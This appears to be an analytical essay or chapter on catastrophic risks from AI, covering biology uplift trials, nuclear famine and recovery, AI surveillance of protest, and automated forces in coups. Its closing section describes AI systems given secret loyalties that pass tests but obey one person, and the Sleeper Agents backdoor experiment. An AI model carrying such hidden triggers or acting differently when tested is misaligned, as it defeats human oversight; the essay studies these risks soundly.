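A second worry is that AI could help people without much training to produce dangerous diseases. Models do well on written tests of biology, but laboratory work also takes manual skill that is hard to learn from text. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models help novices with laboratory work. The study gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model part of the work of making a virus. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use leading AI models from three companies, without the usual safety filters.

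The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), so the trial found no significant benefit. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. As the weeks passed, the people with AI came to see it as less useful, while those without it increasingly believed it would have helped.

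However, so few people finished that the trial could have missed a real effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. The group with AI did better at most intermediate steps, and a later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated a benefit of about 1.4 times, also with a wide margin of error. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into capable virologists. It provides little evidence about what they could do for trained biologists, or about the more capable models released since.

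AI could also help people attack computer networks. Such an attack probably wouldn't come close to causing a collapse on its own, since a company can restore its servers and engineers can repair a power grid. It would be much more dangerous if it disabled a nuclear state's warning systems during a crisis, or if it cut off food and water supplies while a war or an epidemic kept people from repairing them. Nuclear war is the only route to collapse for which researchers have worked out in detail how billions of people might die.

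### How many a nuclear war would kill

Most of the deaths would come from hunger. Burning cities would send soot into the upper atmosphere, where rain can't wash it out, and block sunlight for years. Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022, *Nature Food*) combined climate, crop and fishery models to estimate the resulting famine. They concluded that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia.

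These estimates could be too high because they assume that countries stop trading food and that farmers do not switch to crops that tolerate the cold. Researchers also disagree about the amount of soot. A team at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, calculated in 2018 that little of the soot from a war between India and Pakistan would rise high enough to cause a nuclear winter, but colleagues of the famine researchers contested the team's assumptions about how cities burn. The estimates could also be too low because they leave out deaths from disease, fighting over food and the breakdown of hospitals.

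Even the worst of these cases would leave a billion people or more alive. The chances of survival would be best in food-exporting countries of the southern hemisphere, such as Australia and New Zealand. A billion is about the world's population in 1800, when Britain was already industrialising. So whether civilisation could recover depends on what the survivors would have left to work with, and on whether something even worse might follow.

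### Why some researchers expect survivors to rebuild

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that the death of everyone would be far worse than the death of 99% of people, because it would also prevent all future generations. It therefore matters whether the survivors of a collapse would die out too. Luisa Rodriguez, who later interviewed Scharre for 80,000 Hours, spent several years on this question. In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction* (2020), she considered only whether the survivors would die out within decades, not whether they might live on indefinitely without advanced technology.

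Luisa Rodriguez thinks a global catastrophe would be unlikely to cause human extinction. Wiblin and Harris (2021), in *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, summarise two of her reasons. Catastrophes strike unevenly and leave some regions largely untouched, and as few as 300 survivors might be enough to eventually restore the population. The number of separate groups also matters a great deal. If the survivors live in 80 groups, each with an independent 90% chance of dying out, the chance that all 80 die out is 0.9^80, or about 0.02%. But the groups' fates may not be independent, because a long winter or a new disease could threaten them all at once.

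Ord is also fairly optimistic about collapse, although he is pessimistic about the century as a whole. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) reports his very rough estimate that humanity has a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe within 100 years. In *The Precipice*, he puts the risk from nuclear war at only about one in 1,000. One reason for his optimism is that people in several parts of the world developed farming and cities independently. Survivors would also have domesticated crops, written knowledge and the remains of the old world to copy.

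The philosopher William MacAskill reaches a similar conclusion in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He notes that Hiroshima regained its pre-war population in little more than a decade. Hiroshima had help from the rest of Japan, however, whereas survivors of a global collapse would have no outside help. MacAskill's main doubt about recovery concerns fossil fuels. Britain industrialised with coal that lay close to the surface, and people have since burned much of the most accessible coal. He therefore sees leaving the rest in the ground partly as insurance against a collapse.

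Luke Kemp, who studies collapse at Cambridge, is more pessimistic. In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), he argues that ordinary people often coped well when ancient states fell because they could grow or gather their own food. Most people today cannot, and they depend on global infrastructure that could fail all at once. He adds that the fighting after a collapse would involve nuclear weapons instead of swords. In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, Manheim similarly argues that certain kinds of complexity make a society fragile, and that this fragility alone could lead to catastrophe. Haydn Belfield's chapter *Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk* (2023) examines how these possibilities are connected.

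The optimists and Kemp disagree less than they seem to. Dependence on infrastructure is a stronger reason to expect more deaths in the first few years, when people who have never farmed run out of food, than to think that the survivors' descendants would still be unable to farm or build 500 years later.

### The Black Death as a test

The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europe's people from 1347 to 1351. It is the best-documented case of a society losing such a large share of its population so quickly. European civilisation did not collapse: kings kept collecting taxes, universities stayed open, and within a few years England and France were fighting each other again. The population took roughly two centuries to recover, but wages rose in many places because workers had become scarce.

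This case shows that losing half the population need not destroy a society's institutions or knowledge. But the plague left survivors with their barns, ploughs and farm animals, and it did not block the sun. Most Europeans also already knew how to grow food. A loss of 50% leaves 50 times as many people as a loss of 99%, enough to fill nearly every important role.

After 1492, disease, war and forced labour reduced the indigenous population of the Americas by perhaps 90% over a century and a half. Indigenous peoples survived, but the Aztec and Inca states never returned, largely because well-armed invaders took over while the population was falling. European kingdoms faced no such conquest after the plague, and they recovered. Whether survivors rebuild may depend more on whether an armed enemy stops them than on their numbers.

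### Eighty million survivors

Suppose a catastrophe killed 99% of humanity, far more than the estimated famine deaths from even the largest nuclear war. About 80 million people would remain, roughly as many as were alive 3,000 years ago. At 1% growth a year, the population would take about 460 years to return to 8 billion. Industry could return sooner, since Great Britain was industrialising in 1801 with only about 10.5 million people. But the survivors could rebuild it only if several conditions were met.

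Survivors would need food while they relearned how to grow it. The world stores about 800 million tonnes of grain, and a person can live on some 200 kilograms a year, so the stocks could feed 80 million people for about 50 years. Most of the grain would rot long before then, but even two or three years' supply would help. However, this assumes that the others died of something besides hunger. After a famine, people would already have eaten the stocks, and the survivors would mostly be those who could still grow food.

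Warming would still affect harvests after the soot cleared. *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* reports that of 16 parts of the Earth system that could tip into a new state, six are likely to do so at 1.5–2°C of warming. The warming would make some regions harder to farm, but 80 million people could choose from the best land in the world.

Common skills would probably survive even if only a random 1% of people did. About a quarter of the world's workers are in farming, so the survivors would include around nine million farm workers. If 1,000 people have a skill, the chance that none of them survives is about one in 23,000, but if only 100 people have it, the chance is 37%. Modern chipmaking depends on many skills that few people have, and those people often work in the same few buildings, so survivors might well lose it for a long time. Steam engines and radios would be easier to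 recover, because thousands of books explain them.

The survivors would also have to live close enough together to trade. Eight regions of ten million people could each support miners, toolmakers and teachers. If the same 80 million were split into 8,000 isolated groups of 10,000, no group could spare enough people from farming to run a steelworks, and each might lose skills that its neighbours still had.

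Fuel is a less serious problem than the depletion argument suggests. Britain mined very roughly two billion tonnes of coal between 1700 and 1850, and the world still has about a trillion tonnes of known reserves. Much of this is too deep for simple tools, but if survivors could reach 1% of it, they would have five times what Britain mined. They could also make charcoal, as parts of Brazil's iron industry still do, and build dams. They wouldn't need to smelt much new iron at first, because buildings, machines and vehicles contain some 30 billion tonnes of steel, nearly 400 tonnes for each survivor. The steel would gradually rust, so a recovery that began after 1,000 years would be harder than one that began after 50.

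None of these conditions seems out of reach, and the survivors would have centuries to meet them. A 99% loss would be an unimaginable disaster, but civilisation could probably recover from it if the survivors had some peace.

### Weapons that outlast the war

The strongest objection to this optimism is that survivors might still be under attack. In earlier collapses, armies disbanded once nobody fed or paid them. Autonomous weapons don't need food or wages, and some might keep attacking anything that matched their stored target profiles. Even a few could keep people from gathering in towns, which the previous example suggests they would have to do. Landmines already keep farmers off their land decades after a war.

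AI weapons that could hunt down survivors would also undermine the argument that humanity would survive because some people would be living in separate groups. If 80 groups face independent dangers, they are very unlikely to all die out. But if there is a 10% chance that a single system would hunt down and kill every group, the chance of extinction is at least 10%, however many groups there are. Somebody would have to build such a system, and few governments have a reason to want one.

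Machines also wear out. If 20% of an army of a million unattended drones failed each year, about 11,500 would still work after 20 years and one or two after 60. In practice most would stop within days, when their batteries ran down. Solar power could keep some running longer, and well-made sentry guns or mines might last for decades. A delay of 60 years is short compared with the centuries that recovery would take anyway. To block recovery permanently, the weapons would need repairs, spare parts and new chips, which would require a working industry.

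Repeated wars are a more plausible obstacle. *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* defines recovery as regaining technology up to, but not beyond, what a civilisation needs to cause its own collapse, so every recovery brings back the danger. If survivors had a 95% chance of rebuilding each time, the chance of recovering from every collapse would fall below half only at the 14th. If each round used up easily reached resources, so that the chances of rebuilding were 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 50%, civilisation would have only about a 15% chance of recovering from all five collapses.

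These figures assume that people never learn to avoid the next war. They might never learn, but the survivors would have a strong reason to try and a long time to do so before they could make advanced chips again.

If a group of survivors kept the weapons and the industry behind them, civilisation would not have ended everywhere. That group could decide who farmed, who traded and who was allowed to rebuild. *Metacrisis Salon #9*, a summary of a talk by Kemp, lists what he thinks has sustained dominating states since Mesopotamia: resources that rulers can loot, weapons that they can monopolise, and land that people can't easily leave. A group with the only working drones would have such weapons from the start. The main obstacle to recovery would then be the group's rule, whose survival would depend on the same things as any other tyranny's survival.

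## Surveillance and organised opposition

Outside rivals, internal resistance and failed succession have ended totalitarian regimes, which force a whole population to serve the state, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Orwell would hate AI* (2024). Even the most successful of these regimes rarely survive more than a few decades, the article says. Foreign armies defeated Nazi Germany after 12 years and the Khmer Rouge after four. Internal resistance can come from popular protest or from competing political groups. Succession fails a regime when a new leader loosens the system, as Mikhail Gorbachev did a few years before the Soviet Union collapsed. A permanent tyranny would have to overcome all three threats. AI surveillance matters most for internal resistance, because people who want to overthrow a government usually have to find one another first.

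### What it costs to watch everyone

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had almost 100,000 regular employees by 1989. According to Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright, in *How Technology Strengthens Autocracy*, it also had between 500,000 and two million informants, in a country of about 16 million. That means between one person in 27 and one in eight worked for the Stasi or informed for it. They opened letters, listened to telephone calls and reported on colleagues, and someone had to read the reports. Few dictatorships could afford surveillance on this scale.

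AI models can do much of the listening and reading that surveillance requires. A language model can search every message a government intercepts for plans to go on strike, including messages that never use the word "strike". *AI Surveillance and Social Progress*, a July 2026 essay by Bruce Schneier and Jon Penney on Schneier on Security, argues that such surveillance makes the Stasi's methods look archaic. In 2020, CNAS, a Washington think tank, pointed out that a program can read people's text messages without being paid.

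Someone still has to pay for the computing. In March 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The most important question nobody’s asking about AI*, estimated the cost of using AI to process images from all 100 million security cameras in the United States. He assumed one frame from each camera every ten seconds, 1,000 tokens (the units in which models process data) per frame, and a price of 10 cents per million tokens. The annual cost would be about $315 per camera, or roughly $30 billion for all of them. If the price fell tenfold every year, as Patel expects, the annual cost would drop to $3 billion after one year and $300 million after two.

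If people watched the cameras instead, and each guard could follow 20 screens, 100 million cameras would need five million guards at any moment. Covering every hour of the week would take about 21 million guards, each working 40 hours a week. At $40,000 each, they would cost $840 billion a year, about 27 times Patel's figure for AI, and they would make up about one in eight American workers.

Patel's estimate covers the cost of processing the pictures, but not the cost of connecting millions of privately owned cameras, storing the results and sending police to act on them. The tenfold fall in price every year is a forecast, and one frame every ten seconds would miss a lot. But even if the estimate is several times too low, AI would still be much cheaper than guards. Patel adds that Americans have no constitutional protection for data they share with a bank or phone company, so lack of staff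 has limited surveillance more than the law has.

There is some evidence that police forces replace people with software. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) found in *AI-tocracy* that Chinese police departments hired significantly fewer people in the year after they bought facial-recognition AI, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks. A 2018 contract with a city police department in Heilongjiang province called for a system covering at least 30 million people.

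Cheap monitoring also produces false alarms. Suppose 10,000 people in a country of 100 million are organising against the government, and software flags 99% of them but also 1% of everybody else. It would flag 9,900 organisers and about a million other people, so only one flag in a hundred would be correct. A second, independent check of the same accuracy would raise that to about one in two. A government that has messages, locations and bank records could run several checks, but their errors would probably overlap. A ruthless government might arrest everyone flagged, but *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) cites research suggesting that indiscriminate repression can provoke a backlash and strengthen the opposition.

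### Ten people and a march

The sociologist Mark Granovetter proposed a model in 1978 that helps explain why catching a few organisers early could matter so much. In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must have joined a protest before that person will.

Suppose ten people will each join a march once a certain number of others are marching, and their thresholds run from 0 to 9. The person with threshold 0 starts alone, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all ten are marching. If the police arrest the person with threshold 0 the night before, the person with threshold 1 waits for somebody else to start and no one marches, even though the other nine are as angry as they were before.

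The police might not have to arrest anyone to stop the march. If people think cameras will identify them, each may wait for one more person to join first. The thresholds then run from 1 to 10, so again nobody marches. CNAS similarly says of surveillance in general that citizens change their behaviour without any physical force once they assume the government is watching.

But an early arrest may only delay the protest. If food prices rise and everyone becomes willing to march with one fewer companion, the remaining nine people have thresholds of 0 to 8 and they all march. If the police had also arrested the person whose threshold was originally 1, the same rise in prices would not have been enough to start the protest.

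A real country also has more than one person willing to go first. Suppose there are ten each year, any of whom could set off a protest, and the police have the same independent chance of catching each one beforehand.

| Chance of catching each starter | Chance that at least one gets through in a year |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 65% |
| 99% | 10% |
| 99.9% | 1% |

If every protest that started brought down the government, a regime with a 99% chance of catching each protest starter would have an even chance of lasting only about seven years. At 99.9%, that would rise to about 69 years. For an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, the police could miss only about one starter in 14,000. But most protests don't bring down governments. If one in a hundred did, the police would need to catch only 99.3% of starters to give the regime the same chance of lasting 1,000 years. Surveillance therefore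 doesn't have to be perfect to protect a regime that can survive most protests.

Slee (2012), in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, complains that popular accounts of "Twitter revolutions" in the Arab world left out important parts of Granovetter's model. The ten-person example also leaves something out, namely organisations. Even if the police arrest the original starter, the people with thresholds 1 and 9 may belong to the same union and have promised to turn up together. The person with threshold 2 then sees two marchers and joins, and soon all nine remaining people are marching.

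Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Democracy Dies in Data Centers* cites research on Tunisia and Egypt after the uprisings of 2011. Tunisia had a large, independent labour union that pressed the new government to become democratic, whereas Egypt's rulers had suppressed or co-opted such groups. Organisations make protest less dependent on one brave person, but their meetings, membership lists and messages also make them easier for AI to find than someone who suddenly decides to march.

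### Why governments are surprised too

The economist Timur Kuran used a related model to explain why revolutions surprise almost everyone. He argues that people who dislike their government tend to hide their dislike as long as the opposition looks weak, a habit he calls preference falsification. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) concludes that a government that seems unshakeable can lose its support after the opposition appears to grow slightly, even if the cause was trivial.

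Suppose two quiet towns have nine people each, and each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be marching before they join. In the first town, one person has each threshold from 1 to 9. In the second, everyone has a threshold of 8. If one outsider arrives and starts marching, everyone in the first town will join, while nobody in the second will. Police watching the streets before the outsider came would have seen no difference between the two towns.

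Participants in a revolution can be as badly informed as the police. In an interview with Persuasion, Kuran recalled that weeks before the February Revolution of 1917, Lenin told an audience that he would never see the great revolution. Kuran said people could predict such events if everyone's preferences "were written on their foreheads".

AI might come close to that by reading private messages. But people who know that a machine reads their messages can falsify their preferences there too. Information also may not be enough to stop a protest. East Germany's Stasi knew about the Monday demonstrations in Leipzig, which started from the same church every week. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched anyway, and the security forces let them. By then, the government's problem was the size of the crowd, and knowing the marchers' names would not have solved it.

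Schneier and Penney worry about a slower effect. They point out that attitudes to same-sex relationships and marijuana changed partly because some people broke the rules and showed others that nothing terrible followed. If surveillance prevents such rule-breaking, people may never form the private opinions that Kuran's model assumes they already have. This could make a regime more durable than arrests would. The effect is very hard to test, however, and East Germans kept opinions of their own through forty years of communist rule.

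### What the evidence shows about protest

Beraja and colleagues provide the best evidence that AI surveillance reduces unrest. They combined data on 9,267 protests, political demands and threats that news sources reported in China between 2014 and 2020 with almost three million government purchasing contracts. Local police bought more facial-recognition AI in the quarter after unrest. This makes the AI's effect hard to measure, because a simple comparison between places might suggest that AI causes unrest.

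The researchers got around this by using weather that makes people more likely to protest, which no police department can control. Such weather led to less unrest in places where the police had already bought more AI. Where a department's stock of AI was one standard deviation larger (a standard deviation measures how much places typically differ), the effect of the weather was about a quarter smaller. With a matching increase in AI and high-resolution cameras together, the effect was about half as large. Cameras alone made no difference, and neither did AI bought by hospitals, schools and other non-police bodies.

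These results are careful but imprecise. In the version with the most controls, AI alone gives a reduction of about 28%, with a margin of error running from roughly 2% to 54%. Although the weather was random, departments did not buy AI at random, so those that bought it may have differed in other ways the researchers did not measure. Most of the events they counted were local disputes, few of which threatened the Communist Party's rule. Beraja and colleagues say they do not think AI is the main reason for China's political stability, at least so far.

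The effect on surveillance companies may matter more in the long run. Companies that won police contracts after unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of 48.6%, and became three times as likely to start exporting. Unrest therefore led the government to pay for better surveillance, which other governments could then buy.

Frantz and colleagues studied dictatorships around the world from 2001 to 2017. They built an index of digital repression from experts' ratings of six practices, including censorship, monitoring of social media and internet shutdowns, so AI was only a small part of what they measured. When a dictatorship moved up the index by one unit, slightly more than a standard deviation, its chance of facing a protest in a given year fell by 4 to 6 percentage points, from an average of 58%.

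In Cambodia, for example, the government blocked Facebook for a time in 2013, set up a "Cyber War Team" in 2014 and tightened its control of telecommunications companies in 2015. The number of protests fell from 36 in 2014 to one in 2017. But the government also used brute force against the protesters, so it is difficult to say how much the digital measures contributed. Frantz and colleagues found that digital repression tends to go along with more torture and political killing, probably because it helps the police identify whom to target.

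The evidence that digital repression keeps regimes in power is much weaker. Dictatorships that used more of it were about 1.3 percentage points less likely to collapse in a given year, against an average risk of 3.7%, but this result disappeared under some other statistical methods. When each regime was followed over time, increases in digital repression had no significant effect on its survival. In the same study, the typical dictatorship had lasted about ten years before 2000 and almost 25 years since. Digital technology is only one possible reason for this change. Coups also became much rarer, and the dictatorships still in power in 2000 were presumably the ones that were good at surviving.

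Even if the more favourable estimate is right, regimes would still be far from permanent. With a 3.7% yearly risk of collapse, half of all regimes are gone within 19 years. Reducing the risk to 2.4% extends that to 29 years, but a regime would need a yearly risk about 35 times lower still to have an even chance of lasting 1,000 years.

Ending all protest would not be enough either. Between 2001 and 2017, protests brought down 23% of the dictatorships that fell. If surveillance had prevented all those cases and changed nothing else, a dictatorship's yearly risk of falling would have dropped from 3.8% to about 2.9%. Elections ended another 23%, often during mass protests. If those cases had been prevented too, the risk would have been about 2%, and half of the regimes would still have fallen within 34 years. The remaining causes include coups and foreign invasions, which street cameras do little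 to prevent.

These figures come from a period before governments had today's AI, and newer research has not yet measured its effect on how long regimes last. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) uses public documents and reporting to compare six AI systems, from conception to current use, for surveillance, policing or military targeting in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. It found centralised personal data, weak rules against misuse, and mainly nominal human supervision in democracies as well as autocracies. The study does not estimate effects on protest, but it suggests that an elected leader who wanted to become a dictator might find much of the equipment already in place.

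### Rulers misled by fear

In 2022 the political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace raised what is probably the main objection to the idea that AI will make autocrats secure. Dictators have always struggled to learn what people think, because frightened citizens keep quiet and frightened officials report good news. An AI system trained on what those people say and write would learn from the same distorted information, and the ruler could then mistake its output for an objective view of the country.

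Suppose 40% of a population oppose the government, but only a quarter of them dare to show it, even in private messages. A system that analysed a million people would estimate opposition at 10%, with a margin of error of less than a tenth of a percentage point, and would be 30 points too low. Now suppose a crackdown raises real opposition to 50% but frightens nine out of ten opponents into silence. Visible opposition falls to 5%, so the crackdown appears to have worked and the ruler has reason to order another.

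Better models might reduce this distortion by relying less on what people say and more on what they do. Somebody who praises the leader online but moves savings abroad and avoids official parades may be hiding their real views. Frantz and colleagues think new technology can help dictators with their information problem, and cite evidence that China's government already uses it for this. Censors there often leave complaints about local corruption online, which lets the central government check on officials who might otherwise conceal their failures.

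A model can only learn which behaviour reveals hidden opposition if it has examples of people whose real opinions are known. Confessions are unreliable because people under pressure often confess falsely. Failed uprisings would provide better examples, but they are rare, and the people who join the next one may behave differently. More computing power does not remove this difficulty, although a government with detailed records of several uprisings would be better placed than one that had never faced any.

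Finding the person who organised yesterday's march is also much easier than estimating how many people would join tomorrow's. In November 2022, protests against Covid restrictions spread to many cities in China, one of the most closely watched countries in the world. Despite their surveillance, the authorities seemed unprepared for how many people had lost patience. Police then used phone records and cameras to track down people who had taken part, which made it dangerous for them to protest again. The government also dropped most of the restrictions within weeks.

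The information problem counts more against the claim that AI can make a regime permanent than against the claim that it can suppress organised opposition. A government can catch organisers while badly misjudging public opinion. But over centuries, a government that keeps mistaking silence for approval is likely to make serious errors, such as starting a ruinous war or overlooking a famine that officials are afraid to report.

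### Encryption and citizens' own AI

Citizens can also make themselves harder to watch by using end-to-end encryption, which scrambles a message so that only the sender's and recipient's devices can read it. A government that intercepts a billion encrypted messages can't use a language model to read them without first breaking into individual phones, which is slower and more expensive than reading everything in bulk.

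Encryption gives only limited protection. It usually doesn't hide which phones are near each other, and a network operator may still be able to see who uses an encrypted service and when. It also fails if the phone is compromised. In Egypt, attackers whom investigators linked to the government installed software on dissidents' phones that let them read files and emails and track the owners' movements. Frantz and colleagues report that the authorities arrested at least 33 opposition figures as a result. A dictatorship can also ban encrypted apps, or treat anyone who uses one as a suspect. The Georgetown essay recommends posting less online and using virtual private networks, which disguise a user's internet traffic, but that advice works best where such networks are legal.

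As a last resort, a government can shut down the internet, as Iran did during protests in November 2019. This stops people from organising online, but it also cuts off much of the data that AI surveillance depends on, and businesses lose money during the shutdown.

AI can help the opposition too. A small group could use it to translate appeals, search leaked documents for evidence of corruption or find weaknesses in government software. Some capable models run on a private computer, where no company or official can see the questions. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Strong Yet Brittle* argues that dependence on digital control will become a weakness for authoritarian governments. In 2021, for example, Belarusian hackers stole police databases and published information about officers and alleged informants. The leak embarrassed the government but didn't bring down the country's ruler, Alexander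 Lukashenko.

The government would probably have the advantage in such a contest. Without recruiting any informants, it can have AI pose as thousands of dissidents, so that real ones no longer know whom to trust. It also controls the telephone networks and can restrict who buys advanced chips. Amodei's fear that citizens would have no powerful AI of their own is therefore reasonable where a dictatorship controls its borders and data centres, but less so where people can still get good models from abroad and run them on ordinary computers.

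CNAS's *Digital Dictators* (2020) expects a "cat-and-mouse dynamic" between citizens and governments. The results on protest fit that description, since they do not clearly favour either side. In the study by Frantz and colleagues, digital repression became somewhat less effective over time at preventing protests altogether, but more effective at reducing their number. Even when software identifies an organiser, somebody still has to make the arrest, which is a problem for a government whose police or soldiers might refuse.

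## Armies and economies that need fewer people

The risk that police will refuse an order has long limited what governments can do. In the sixteenth century the French writer Étienne de La Boétie pointed out that a tyrant has only two eyes and two hands, and that his subjects supply the rest. Soldiers can hold their fire, officials can lose files, workers can strike and taxpayers can hide their income. If machines did the fighting and most of the work, people could still refuse, but the ruler would lose much less when they did.

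Suppose a coup needs ten army units, and each has an independent 90% chance of obeying. The chance that all ten obey is about 35%. If machines that always obey replace eight of the units, that chance rises to 81%. Real officers watch one another, so both obedience and refusal tend to spread, but replacing units with such machines would still raise the chance that all ten obey.

This dependence on people may also explain some of their rights. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) draws on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they needed their citizens' labour, taxes and military service. A state that needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend the vote. An online essay, *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, suggests that robot soldiers could reverse this. One reader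 objected that pikes and gunpowder had ended the dominance of armoured horsemen by about 1500, long before ordinary Europeans could vote. Military usefulness therefore gives people bargaining power, but they can wait centuries to gain much from it.

### Leipzig, Moscow and Beijing

In October 1989, the authorities in Leipzig assembled thousands of police, soldiers and factory militiamen for a protest march. Some of them had already said they would not use force. Three local party officials joined the conductor Kurt Masur in a public appeal for calm. The city's acting party chief telephoned Berlin for instructions, got no clear answer in time, and ordered his forces to hold back. They obeyed and let the march pass. He had hesitated partly because he would have had to answer for a massacre, and because his men might have refused to carry it out.

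In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Some crews went over to Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, who was resisting from the parliament building. The plotters wanted an elite KGB unit to storm the building, but the unit's officers concluded that an assault would kill a great many people and stayed away. The coup collapsed on its third day.

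Soldiers who refuse orders do not always stop a ruler. In 1989 Xu Qinxian, who commanded one of China's best armies, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The government arrested him and gave the job to other officers, and the army killed at least several hundred people. A ruler with many units can look for some that will shoot, often by bringing in troops from far away. Automation would therefore remove a check that has worked only some of the time.

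### Six hours in Seoul

South Korea offers a more recent test, which its courts have examined in detail. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared the country's first martial law in more than 40 years. He accused opposition lawmakers of collaborating with North Korean communists and suspended political activity and press freedom. Under the constitution, a president must lift martial law if a majority of all members of the National Assembly demands it. The outcome therefore depended on whether 151 of its 300 members could reach the chamber.

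Yoon sent hundreds of soldiers to the Assembly, election offices and other sites. Special forces smashed the Assembly's windows and scuffled with protesters, according to the Milwaukee Independent. Some lawmakers climbed walls to get in, and according to Carnegie Endowment (2025), others forced their way past soldiers. Yoon ordered the troops to drag lawmakers out, according to I-CONnect's *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon*.

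They didn't do it. Kwak Jong-keun, who commanded the special forces, later said he had received such an order and had not carried it out. A colonel from another unit testified that he had told reinforcements not to cross a bridge on the way to the Assembly. At about 1 a.m. the 190 lawmakers who had got in voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it six hours after declaring it. The Constitutional Court later attributed the quick vote to resistance by citizens and to soldiers and police carrying out their orders half-heartedly.

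Lawmakers impeached Yoon on 14 December 2024. When investigators came to arrest him on 3 January 2025, his security service turned them away. A judge said he had used the service "like a private army" (Associated Press, 2026). When the investigators returned on 15 January, most of the guards stood aside.

The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office that April. In February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced him to life in prison for leading an insurrection, and he appealed. Koo's *Yoon Sentenced to Life in Prison for Spearheading Insurrection* reports that Yoon's defence minister received 30 years and the former national police chief 12. Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026) covers a separate case about secret drone flights over Pyongyang in October 2024. Prosecutors said Yoon ordered the flights to provoke North Korea and so create a pretext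 for martial law.

### The same night with automated units

If Yoon had instead commanded ground robots and small drones that could surround a building in minutes and stop anyone on a list, he would have needed to keep out only 40 of the 190 lawmakers who got in. The remaining 150 would have been one short of a majority. No colonel would have halted the machines at a bridge, and automated guards would have followed the same orders on 15 January as on 3 January. The long prison sentences also give South Korean officers a reason to refuse the next such order, but they would not deter a machine from carrying it out.

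Even so, sealing the Assembly would not have given Yoon control of the country. The Associated Press' *Former South Korean President Yoon receives life sentence for imposing martial law* (2026) calls his attempt a "poorly-planned power grab", and the leader of his own party opposed it. Lawmakers might have met elsewhere. By morning he would have needed broadcasters, civil servants and banks to cooperate, and workers could have gone on strike.

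The machines might also have stopped Yoon. In April 2026, an appeals court held that public officials must act lawfully and need not follow unlawful instructions, according to The Korea Herald's *Yoon Suk Yeol's sentence rises to 7 years in prison on appeal*. Engineers could try to build that requirement into a weapon, for example by making it unable to bar elected members from their legislature. Such a weapon would have rejected the order immediately, whereas the officers had to decide under pressure, with their careers at stake. Automation would have helped Yoon only if nobody had built in such a rule or he could have had it removed.

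### What defections are worth to a protest movement

The best-known statistics on defection come from *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan. They compiled 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence for a territory. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. They argue this is because far more people will join a peaceful campaign, and a large and varied crowd is more likely to include a soldier's relatives and neighbours.

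They also found that nonviolent campaigns were about 46 times more likely to succeed when security forces defected. This number is best read as a ratio of odds. If a campaign has a 25% chance of success without defections, its odds are 1 to 3. Multiplying those odds by 46 gives about 15 to 1, or a 94% chance with defections.

The real effect of defections is probably smaller. Soldiers often change sides when they can see that the government is about to fall, so some defections result from a campaign's success. The data may also miss protests that governments crushed before they grew large enough to count as campaigns. Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley later showed that many supposedly nonviolent movements involved riots, stones or petrol bombs. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns had succeeded since 2010, compared with about 8% of violent ones.

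Defections would still matter even if all these criticisms were correct. If an automated force made them impossible, a crowd could still pressure a government by disrupting the economy, but it would lose one of its best ways to win. Many officials compromise because they are unsure whether the troops will obey, so they would also have less reason to make concessions early.

### Loyal machines, secret loyalties and exclusive access

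*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group might use advanced AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. It identifies three risk factors, each of which replaces a different kind of human cooperation.

One danger is an AI workforce loyal to a single leader. A president who wants to do something illegal today needs officials to draft orders, move money and command troops, and any of them might resign or talk to a journalist. If AI systems did those jobs and obeyed the president rather than the law, he could give the same orders without anyone finding out. The armed forces wouldn't have to be fully automated, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed in its barracks.

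Someone with access to an AI system's training could also give it a secret loyalty, making it behave normally in tests but obey one person when called on. The army might then buy the system without knowing about the sabotage. If AI systems help to build their successors, this one could pass its loyalty on, so a single act of sabotage could affect every later generation.

Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic demonstrated a simple version of this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained a language model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when the year was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A planted trigger is much easier to build than a loyalty that guides an AI through a months-long conspiracy, but the experiment shows that good behaviour in tests doesn't prove a system is safe.

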